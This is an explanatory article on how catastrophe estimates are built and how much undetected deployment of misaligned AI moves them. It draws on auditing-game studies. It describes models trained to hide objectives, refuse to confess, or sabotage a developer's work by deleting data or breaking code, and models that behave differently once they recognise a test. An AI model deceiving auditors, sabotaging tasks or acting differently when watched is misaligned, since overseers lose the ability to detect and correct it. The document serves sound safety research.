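# Undetected deployment of misaligned AI: how far this one factor moves estimates of AI catastrophe

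## How AI catastrophe estimates are built from separate probabilities

An estimate of AI catastrophe is a probability that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nothing like this has happened before, so forecasters can't calculate the probability from past cases. Instead, they often break the event into stages, estimate the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. In one stage, someone deploys a dangerous system after it is built, either because they missed the danger or because they saw it and went ahead anyway.

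If a developer's pre-release tests miss 90% of dangerous systems, rather than the 10% an optimist had assumed, the total risk estimate rises at most ninefold, provided nothing else changes. The increase may be far smaller, because some of the risk does not depend on how good the tests are. A developer may release a system despite knowing its flaws, and some routes to catastrophe do not depend on tests missing a dangerous system.

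A high miss rate is plausible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that handing safety research to AI agents could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced system has the aims its developers wanted, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or probes of the system's internal workings, and judge how much it reveals. The paper describes how errors could arise but does not estimate how often they would.

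### Misalignment, deployment and catastrophe

In these estimates, a misaligned system is an AI system that would pursue aims its developers did not intend, in ways that could do very large harm. Incompetence alone does not make a system misaligned. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it forecast a price wrongly, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, since it was still trying to do what the designer wanted.

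There is less agreement on how bad a system's aims must be for it to count as misaligned. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that on a loose definition, a system that valued human green-tea drinking slightly too much would count. An argument for catastrophe requires a much worse flaw, such as giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans. A test's miss rate therefore depends on the definition used. A test that caught every mild flaw but missed the rare dangerous ones would miss few misaligned systems on the loose definition and all of them on the strict one.

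Deployment means putting a system to real use, inside or outside the developer's organisation. Carlsmith describes it as the move from a testing environment into a position of real-world influence. He treats it as a single moment for simplicity, though in practice developers often widen a system's influence gradually. He also allows for "unintentional deployment", where a system breaks out of its test environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it.

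Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Other forecasters count different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, separates a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the existential outcomes that might follow it. Two overall estimates are comparable only if they cover the same event and the same period.

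### Multiplying conditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, written P(B | A) and read "the probability of B given A". The multiplication rule joins the two:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

A third stage C adds a factor P(C | A and B), and so on for each later stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that these factors can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent. Each number after the first must be conditional on the earlier stages having occurred.

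In an invented example, there is a 40% chance that alignment proves hard, and a harmful failure has a 65% chance if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The probability of both hard alignment and a harmful failure is 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%, which is also the overall probability of a harmful failure. A forecaster who mistakenly multiplied 40% by 26% would get 10.4%, because the calculation would count the uncertainty about hardness twice.

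Splitting the question also lets forecasters use different evidence at each stage, such as engineering evidence on whether alignment is hard and evidence about firms and governments on who deploys what. Two people whose totals differ by a factor of ten can find the stage where they disagree. Carlsmith offers his own numbers mainly to communicate his guesses and make disagreement more productive.

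A chain of stages covers only one route to an existential outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the total probability of such an outcome as the probability that it happens with a specified catastrophe plus the probability that it happens without one, for example through a gradual and permanent loss of human power. A forecaster who leaves out the second term assumes it is zero.

### Carlsmith's six premises

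Carlsmith's report is a much-discussed worked example of the method. It is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, choosing actions using a model of the world. And they have strategic awareness, meaning their models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over humans.

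He worries that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, because power helps with almost any objective. He calls a system "practically" aligned in this respect if it never does so on the inputs it will actually receive. Full alignment requires the same for every physically possible input. The six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

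| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to develop APS systems that would be practically aligned if deployed than ones that would be practically misaligned but are at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
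| 4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises, and he leaves out other kinds of scenarios, such as humans using AI to seize power. In a May 2022 note, he put his estimate above 10% but gave only the new total. The increase could come from any of the premises, or from small rises in several, so the note does not show whether he had changed his mind about testing.

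He treats the individual numbers as tentative degrees of belief, and the 40% for premise 3 is not based on any experiment. For premise 5, he reasons that a trillion dollars of damage, which he likens to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from disempowering everyone, but that a world that had let things go so far would be in serious trouble.

Thorstad disputes the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. He observes that money helps with most of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To cause a catastrophe, AI systems would have to want power and also care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to get it. He finds the existing arguments for that too weak. If he is right, the quality of the tests also matters less, because the estimate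 multiplies the probabilities together and the effect of changing one depends on all the others. A misaligned system that the tests miss adds little to the total if it never seeks much power.

The number of premises is partly a matter of choice, because a forecaster can merge or divide stages. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. Some critics think that long chains of premises lower the estimate. Detection is a stage that Carlsmith merged with others.

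### Where detection sits in the six premises

None of the six percentages is the probability that a misaligned system passes its tests. Premise 3 comes closest. Its full wording includes the parenthesis "(even if relevant decision-makers don't know this)", and a system whose misalignment nobody has noticed could easily look attractive to deploy. But the premise compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks, and Carlsmith's 40% is his confidence that one is much harder than the other. It can't be used to derive the share of misaligned systems that tests would miss.

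Carlsmith's comments on the premise show that his 40% covers several routes to a misaligned but attractive system. One is deception, where a system that would gain from deployment behaves well under test and nobody catches it. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but fairly specific, because the system has to care about getting deployed and has to deceive people who are on the lookout for deception. Without successful deception, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems ahead of time. Decision-makers may also overrate their ability to predict or control a system, or competition may make them willing to deploy one that they know or suspect is misaligned. The 40% therefore includes both misalignment that nobody detects and misalignment that decision-makers detect but choose to ignore.

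Premise 4 also requires that somebody has deployed the systems, that the systems then meet inputs that trigger harmful behaviour, and that earlier, smaller failures (which Carlsmith calls "warning shots") have not prompted an adequate response. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to start using APS systems even at the risk of failure, and others to feel pressure to follow. Premise 5 covers detection after deployment. For example, a laboratory might notice its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down, correcting a failure that its earlier tests did not prevent.

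Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith discusses what determines whether decision-makers hold accurate beliefs about a system. The determinants include how much effort developers put into gathering evidence, how powerful their tools are, how closely test conditions resemble real use, and whether the AI itself manipulates the tests. A detection factor would depend on all of these, but he doesn't assign a number to any of them.

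So the question about 10% and 90% has no definite answer in his model. Suppose two readers both learn that tests are much worse than they had thought. One raises premise 3 from 40% to 50%, leaves the rest alone, and gets a total of 6.4%. The other raises premise 3 to 60% and premise 4 to 80%, and gets 9.5%. These adjustments are invented for illustration. The readers agree about the tests but can reach different totals because the six premises don't include a rule for converting a miss rate into a change in premise 3 or premise 4.

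Participants in a later workshop on a software version of the model noticed the same gap. They stressed that detecting misalignment would affect deployment, and said the model had not made this effect clear enough. Several wanted to split premise 3 into the likelihood of building misaligned APS systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. The split would help, because premise 3 can be true even if some developers build aligned systems, but it would not supply a probability that tests fail to detect misalignment.

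The gap is not peculiar to Carlsmith. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing (p₃), and that it is non-corrigible, meaning that humans cannot correct it (p₄). Doom can come through misalignment, or through an aligned AI that is non-corrigible, which gives

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

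In this chain, takeover comes before misalignment, and none of the four terms is the probability that a developer's tests miss the misalignment. Better testing could lower p₂ by keeping dangerous systems out of use, but the formula doesn't specify by how much, so a forecaster would have to estimate that.

### Alignment difficulty, takeoff speed and sensitivity analysis

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build a capable system that is not misaligned. Carlsmith distinguishes how hard this is in absolute terms from how hard it is compared with building a misaligned system that still looks good enough to use. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, particularly if developers search for systems that score well on some measure without understanding them deeply. He is much less sure about practical alignment, because it depends on what a system can do and on the situations it will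 encounter.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. Writers often conflate it with other ideas, such as a sudden break from earlier trends, one group pulling far ahead of the rest, or a system improving itself. Carlsmith treats these as separate, since a takeoff can be fast and still follow the existing trend, with no group far ahead. He doesn't assume a fast takeoff or any of the others, and thinks serious risk can arise in a slow takeoff too. Speed matters to him partly because a fast takeoff leaves less time between the first warning shots and the arrival of highly capable systems.

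A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when one input changes. The analyst chooses a low and a high value that the evidence allows, computes the total at each, and compares the two. An analyst can also change several inputs together, as Carlsmith did when low and high values for his premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. To analyze detection this way, the model must include the chance of failing to detect misalignment as a separate input.

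The comparison is useful for making decisions. A funder might be deciding whether to fund a large study of how often tests miss misaligned systems or work on making systems aligned in the first place. If moving the input from 10% to 90% barely changes the total, the funder would learn little about overall risk from the study. If it moves the total past the point at which a developer would delay a release, or a government would forbid one, the study could be very valuable. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. This value is zero if no possible finding would change the decision, even if the input has a large effect on the total.

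## Defining the undetected-deployment factor and writing the formula

None of Carlsmith's six percentages isolates detection, and an older model has the same gap. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it. Near the top are six conditions that must all hold, including that somebody builds an AI that can repeatedly improve itself and that attempts to give it safe goals fail. Whether anyone noticed the unsafe goals isn't one of the six. They didn't assign probabilities because many of the inputs were highly uncertain.

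An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each later success or failure of a safety system or a human operator (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The formula below is a small event tree with a branch for detection. It starts when a developer has built a candidate system, meaning one it might deploy.

### The formula term by term

P = m × [u + (1 − u)k] × h + r

P is the total probability of an AI catastrophe. The values in the table are round numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates of the real risk.

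| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| m, misalignment probability | Probability that the candidate system is misaligned | 0.4 |
| u, undetected-deployment factor | Probability that a developer deploys a misaligned system, once built, without detecting the misalignment | 0.5 |
| k, override rate | Probability that a developer deploys a system after detecting its misalignment | 0.2 |
| h, harm probability | Probability of catastrophe given that a developer deploys a misaligned system | 0.25 |
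| r, other routes | Probability of AI catastrophe by routes that do not depend on u | 0.02 |

The square bracket gives the probability that a misaligned system reaches deployment, with or without detection:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

Multiplying by m and h gives the risk from misaligned deployment, and adding r gives the total:

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.06

0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, or 8%

Of those eight percentage points, five come from undetected misalignment, one from overrides and two from other routes.

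The distinction between u and k has precedents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes cases where people know they have failed to align a system from cases where they have failed but are confident they succeeded. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify the ways people could deploy a misaligned system whose effects nobody could then stop. Unrecognized misalignment, in which developers overestimate how well aligned the system is, perhaps because it has deceived them, belongs in u. Voluntary deployment belongs in k, because people knowingly release the system, whether out of indifference to human survival, out of malice, or because morally confusing arguments have persuaded them. The override rate k also covers more ordinary cases, such as a firm that sees the flaw but deploys the system anyway because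 it fears losing to a competitor.

### What the formula assumes

Because the formula multiplies k by (1 − u), it assumes that the developer of a misaligned system either deploys it without noticing the flaw or notices the flaw. It leaves out a system that passes its tests but is never deployed, perhaps because it costs too much to run.

An analyst who expects such cases can write v for the miss rate of the whole testing process and d for the probability that a developer deploys a misaligned system that has passed. The bracket becomes vd + (1 − v)k, which equals 0.50 when v = 0.5, d = 0.8 and k = 0.2. Lowering u to 0.4 in the original formula would give 0.52, because it would treat the shelved systems as detected and apply the override rate to them. The running example sets d to 1, which assumes that developers deploy every misaligned system they fail to detect.

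The formula also uses one harm probability, h, for both paths. A developer that knows about a flaw might restrict what the system can do, which would make a catastrophe less likely. If h were 0.25 for undetected systems but 0.10 for knowingly deployed ones, the total would fall from 8% to 7.4%. But a system that can fool its testers may be more dangerous than one that can't, which would justify a higher h on the undetected path.

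Adding r is valid only if no catastrophe is counted in both terms, so the analyst has to define r as the probability of a catastrophe that did not come through a misaligned deployment. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly separates its two routes by multiplying the second by (1 − p₃), the probability that the AI is not misaligned from the outset. The two terms still share causes, since competition between firms can weaken testing and also make misuse more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that probability branches can be disjoint even when their underlying mechanisms interact.

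The analyst might instead estimate each route as if the other did not exist, getting 6% and 2%. If the routes are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.94 × 0.98), or 7.88%, which is close to the 8% that simple addition gives. With estimates of 50% and 30%, addition would give 80%, but the correct figure is 65%.

Some cases don't fit neatly into any term. Critch and Krueger describe a well-meaning team that suspects its system is dangerous and keeps it in the laboratory for experiments, but the system escapes through an accident, a theft or its own efforts. The team had detected the problem but never chose to deploy. An analyst can widen k to include these escapes, which keeps them on the detected branch. Putting them in r is simpler but less exact, because the number of known dangerous systems in laboratories depends on how many the tests catch.

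They also consider systems that become misaligned only after deployment. A pre-deployment test can't find a flaw that doesn't exist yet, so these cases fit better in r. A system that already has the flaw but shows it only in unfamiliar conditions still counts towards m and u.

### Miss rate, joint probability and a passed test

Three probabilities are easy to confuse when using test evidence in this formula. The miss rate is the probability that a misaligned system passes the tests. The joint probability is the probability that a system is misaligned and also passes. The posterior probability is the probability that a system that has passed is misaligned, which is what a developer with a clean result wants to know.

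The relation between the miss rate and the joint probability is standard in industrial inspection. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), a paper about inspection by robots, defines a false accept as a pass for something that should have failed. The joint probability of a false accept is the share of items that should fail multiplied by the probability that such an item passes, which is the miss rate. A false accept can result from a wrong measurement or from an inspection that omits a requirement. A misaligned system can likewise pass because no test covered its flaw.

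The posterior also depends on the false-alarm rate f, the share of aligned systems that the test wrongly flags. Bayes' rule gives

P(misaligned | pass) = (m × miss rate) / [m × miss rate + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to 1,000 candidate systems, of which 400 are misaligned and 600 aligned, using a test with f = 0.1.

| | Miss rate 0.5 | Miss rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems that pass | 200 | 40 |
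| Aligned systems that pass | 540 | 540 |
| All systems that pass | 740 | 580 |
| Joint probability of being misaligned and missed | 20% | 4% |
| Probability of misalignment given a pass | 27% | 7% |

Passing the weaker test lowers the probability of misalignment from 40% to 27%, and passing the stronger one lowers it to 7%.

Only the miss rate is evidence about u, because both are conditional on the system being misaligned. In the running example, entering the joint probability of 0.20 as u would count m twice and give a total of 5.6% instead of 8%. Entering the posterior of 0.27 would give 6.2%.

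The false-alarm rate, f, does not appear in the formula for P, but it affects how much a pass lowers the probability of misalignment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works with odds, the probability of elevated risk divided by the probability of acceptable risk. A pass multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, the miss rate divided by (1 − f). With a miss rate of 0.1 and f = 0.1, the ratio is one ninth, so a pass divides the odds by nine. If f were 0.85, the test would still catch 90% of misaligned systems but would also flag 85% of aligned ones. The ratio would be two thirds, and a pass would lower the probability of misalignment only from 40% to 31%. A pass provides no information if the test flags aligned and misaligned systems at the same rate.

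To measure the miss rate, an evaluator needs a system known to have the problem. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the problem in them. Even a reported rate may not apply to the real target, which may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The test would then miss the problem more often in the target than in the reference model.

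Setting d to 1 assumes that developers deploy every misaligned system they fail to detect, treating a pass as enough. Under her rule for acting on a result, however, a developer should deploy only if the odds of elevated risk are no higher than the harm from an unnecessary delay divided by the harm from an unsafe deployment. If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as harmful, the odds must be at most 1 to 100. The two passes in the table leave odds of about 37 to 100 and 7 to 100, so a developer following the rule would hold back both systems.

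### Choices to settle before entering numbers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that anyone assigning a probability of catastrophe should specify the event, the deployment context and the period. The running example has one candidate system in a single period, and r covers the other routes in the same period. The example's 8% is therefore not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which covers everything up to 2070. If developers build many systems, m for one system is not the probability that at least one of them is misaligned. Several deployments in one period need a different formula.

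Deployment can be internal or public, and u depends on which kind is counted. Suppose a developer starts using a new system to write its own software in March, tests it in May and releases it in June. The May tests can lower u only for the public release, because internal use has already begun. An analyst who counts only public releases should put harm from internal use in r. The running example includes both kinds of deployment, so the relevant tests are those that finish before the system does any real work.

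The formula also needs a definition of detection, which could range from one researcher's suspicion to a demonstration that convinces the whole company. A lower standard makes u smaller but probably makes k larger, since managers can dismiss a suspicion more easily than proof.

A finding may also never reach the people who decide. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) model audits of AI agents (systems that plan and act with limited supervision). In their model, an audit surfaces a fault only if the auditor catches it, reports it and has evidence for it. They assume a reporting probability of 0.6 for an internal team rather than measuring it.

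Suppose, with that reporting rate, that a test flags 80% of misaligned systems and every report comes with good evidence. Decision-makers then learn about 48% of the misaligned systems. If they override one finding in five and deploy everything else, 61.6% of misaligned systems reach deployment:

0.52 + (0.48 × 0.2) = 0.616

The running example counts misalignment as detected when a credible finding reaches the people who can stop the deployment. An analyst who instead counts the flag itself as detection would set u at 0.20. k must then include the flags that nobody reported, which raises it to 0.52 and gives the same 61.6%. Mixing the definitions, by combining u = 0.20 from the test with k = 0.2 from the decision-makers, wrongly gives 36% because it leaves out the unreported flags.

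Developers often use more than one test, so u may differ from the miss rate of any single test. Two independent tests that each miss half of misaligned systems would together miss a quarter, but they would miss more if they tend to fail on the same systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the chance that two reviewers with the same miss rate p both miss a fault as p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 37.5%. With ρ = 1, it is 50%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect correlated misses when an AI auditor shares a model family or other components with the system it is checking.

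Some developers may not test at all. Critch and Krueger note that developers can fail to recognise how powerful a system is because they never tried to assess it, and the same can happen with misalignment. These systems count as undetected, so the analyst needs a weighted average. If developers test 70% of misaligned systems with a miss rate of 0.1 and deploy the rest untested, then

u = (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.37

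Even a perfect test would leave u at 0.30. Using the most careful laboratory's published miss rate as u for the whole industry would omit this 0.30.

### Double counting in the six-premise estimate

Multiplying Carlsmith's total of 5.1% by u, which gives 2.6% when u = 0.5, is wrong because his third and fourth premises already cover deployment, whether or not decision-makers know about the flaw. The 5.1% therefore includes the chance that a misaligned system gets past its developers. Multiplying by u reduces the estimate for that chance a second time and leaves out the systems that developers deploy knowingly.

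The shortcut can only lower the estimate. An analyst who learned that tests miss 90% of misaligned systems would multiply Carlsmith's figure by 0.9 and report 4.6%, even if Carlsmith had expected the tests to catch far more of them.

The alternative is to replace premises 3 and 4 with separate stages for building a misaligned system, deploying it and seeing it cause harm. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 can't simply be divided, because it is not a share of systems. But his figures for the two premises multiply to 26%, so an analyst can keep his total by choosing values for the new stages that also multiply to 26%. The three middle values in the table are invented, and the others are Carlsmith's.

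| Stage | Probability given earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Premises 1 and 2: APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them | 52% | 52% |
| Developers build a misaligned APS system | 65% | 33.8% |
| They deploy it, with u = 0.5 and k = 0.2 | 60% | 20.3% |
| It seeks power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 66.7% | 13.5% |
| Premise 5: this grows into permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
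| Premise 6: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The formula simplifies considerably by treating all the APS systems built by 2070 as a single candidate, but it has a separate term for detection. If new evidence raised u to 0.75, the deployment stage would rise from 60% to 80% and the total to about 6.9%, with the other stages unchanged.

Carlsmith's total doesn't determine the starting value of u. Middle values of 50%, 80% and 65% also multiply to 26%, and with k = 0.2 they imply a starting u of 0.75. The split makes the assumption about detection explicit, but an analyst still needs other evidence to choose u.

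Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking outside his six premises, but r should not include all of it. His examples include people who build misaligned APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and less advanced systems that seek power. Developers could fail to detect the misalignment in either case, so part of the addition depends on u and belongs in the first term of the formula.

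## Choosing a plausible range from tests of detection methods

The most direct evidence about u comes from tests on systems already known to be misaligned. Researchers usually have to make these systems themselves, by training a flaw into a model. They then ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to look for it, in a test called an auditing game. The share of planted flaws that the auditors miss is a starting point for estimating u.

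A clean result on an ordinary model doesn't give a miss rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether three models from the AI developer Anthropic would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. According to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, none of them did. But the models may have had no inclination to sabotage anything, so the result doesn't show how often the tests would fail to detect such an inclination.

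### Auditing games with planted flaws

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judgement. For the game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They taught the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited errors left out of this training, so the researchers concluded that it had a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to admit this aim.

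Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After some open-ended work, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, after finding the small part of the training data that described the reward models' supposed errors. In the best-performing team, one researcher found this data in 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

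Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The teams' task also differed from the one that matters for u. They knew that something was wrong with the model and had to diagnose it. A team could fail at this and still have seen enough strange behaviour to advise against a release, so an analyst cannot use one failure in four as the miss rate in the formula.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test closer to a real release decision. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, such as by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. They called the saboteurs "overt" because the training did not teach them to make the sabotage hard to detect. An automated auditing agent ran a lightweight version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on all five models and produced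 about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, which the agent had nearly always flagged. But this evidence got lost when the agent summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. He recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

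All three saboteurs were therefore caught when a human read the transcripts, but two were missed when no human did. Decision-makers who saw only the agent's summaries would have missed those two even though the evidence was in the transcripts, and both would count as undetected in the running example.

### Results from a larger set of models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in models, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained the models on either documents that describe the behaviour or conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a stronger or a weaker method. Using all four combinations for each behaviour gave 56 models, all built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In their announcement,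 they reported that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before training with the stronger method and about 2% after it.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run, it could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The miss rates in the table are 100% minus the success rates.

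| Agent's tools, or type of model | Success rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Conversation plus results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Conversation plus the best tool | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Conversation plus the second-best tool | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Conversation plus the third-best tool | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Easiest models, averaged over all tools | 51.3% | 48.7% |
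| Hardest models, averaged over all tools | 22.2% | 77.8% |

The three best tools each used a second AI to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, so the agent didn't have to write them all itself. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings helped on the easiest models, but on average made the agent slightly less successful on models with the stronger training against confession.

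The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. This gap is weak evidence that the miss rate could rise with alignment difficulty.

Success also depended on the behaviour. Using only conversation, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With the Petri results, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. The two approaches tend to miss different flaws, so a developer who used both might miss fewer than with either alone.

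As in the saboteur audit, some misses happened after the evidence had surfaced. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery and gave the wrong answer. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark neither measures nor penalises false alarms on models without one.

### What a small sample can rule out

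Catching three saboteurs out of three sounds like a miss rate of zero, but three cases can't establish that. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of catching n independent cases in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3, the upper bound on the miss rate is 63%. An audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. Kaur applies the same exact method to harmful outputs. If none of a benchmark's 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.57%. Auditing games have far fewer cases, so their bounds are looser.

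| Result | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 catches in 3 | 63% |
| 5 catches in 5 | 45% |
| 10 catches in 10 | 26% |
| 29 catches in 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 catches in 59 | just under 5% |
| 92 catches in 93 | just under 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that a detection method misses fewer than 5% of cases, an evaluator needs to test it on 59 cases and have it catch all of them. If it misses one, the evaluator needs 93 cases, with the other 92 caught.

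The agent working alone missed two of three saboteurs. The same method gives a lower bound of 14% and an upper bound of 98% on its miss rate, each at 95% confidence, which hardly narrows the range. The two benign models provide even less information about false alarms, because clearing both leaves an upper bound of 78% on the false-alarm rate.

The bounds also depend on what counts as one trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. By the same reasoning, the saboteur audit supplies three trials of its ability to catch saboteurs, however many transcripts the agent produced. In the hidden-objective game, all four teams examined the same model, so their results are evidence of how often teams can diagnose that model but only weak evidence of how often they would succeed with others.

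AuditBench is larger, but its runs aren't independent either. It has 16 runs on each of 56 models, which gives 896 results for each set of tools, or 64 for each behaviour. Kaur uses a standard correction for grouped data, which divides the number of results by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With g = 64 and an invented correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 32.5, so the 896 results carry roughly as much information as 28 independent ones. More runs on the same models would make their averages more precise, but wouldn't show how the agent would do on a behaviour outside the 14 tested.

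Even catching all 59 of 59 flaws would only bound the miss rate for flaws like those tested. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on harm in real use unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking those inputs to real use. For auditing games, the assumption is that auditors find real flaws about as often as planted ones.

### Why planted flaws may mislead

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually add them in a short round of extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes only a small, readable part of a model's workings. A flaw that developed throughout the main training might be more spread out. The hidden-objective game had a similar weakness because a small set of documents explained everything wrong with the model, which Anthropic doesn't expect in real cases.

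The saboteurs were even easier to catch, because they committed acts that no honest mistake could explain. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only made its work slightly worse to be much harder to catch. Each poor answer could pass for an error, so auditors might have to compare average performance over many tasks. The researchers had not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

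Other features of the studies make planted flaws harder to find. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, but a misaligned system with no reason to hide might answer when asked. The agent had to name the exact behaviour, whereas a developer needs only enough evidence to delay a release. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with a limited budget for each investigation and no access to the training data. A company auditing its own system could use stronger models and inspect the training data.

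Several of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery and growing enthusiasm, are also far from anything that could cause a catastrophe. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage, so its poor score at detecting these behaviours is weak evidence that it would miss the kind of flaw that counts towards m. In the saboteur audit, the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated agent would have succeeded on its own if the comparison model had been the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

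It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, and future systems add uncertainty. A more capable system may hide a flaw better, but developers will also have more capable auditing agents. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. A range for u based only on their easiest or hardest models would be too narrow.

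### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave well only during tests. The saboteurs in the auditing games were not trained to behave differently under audit, which Treutlein and colleagues name as a limitation of their result.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

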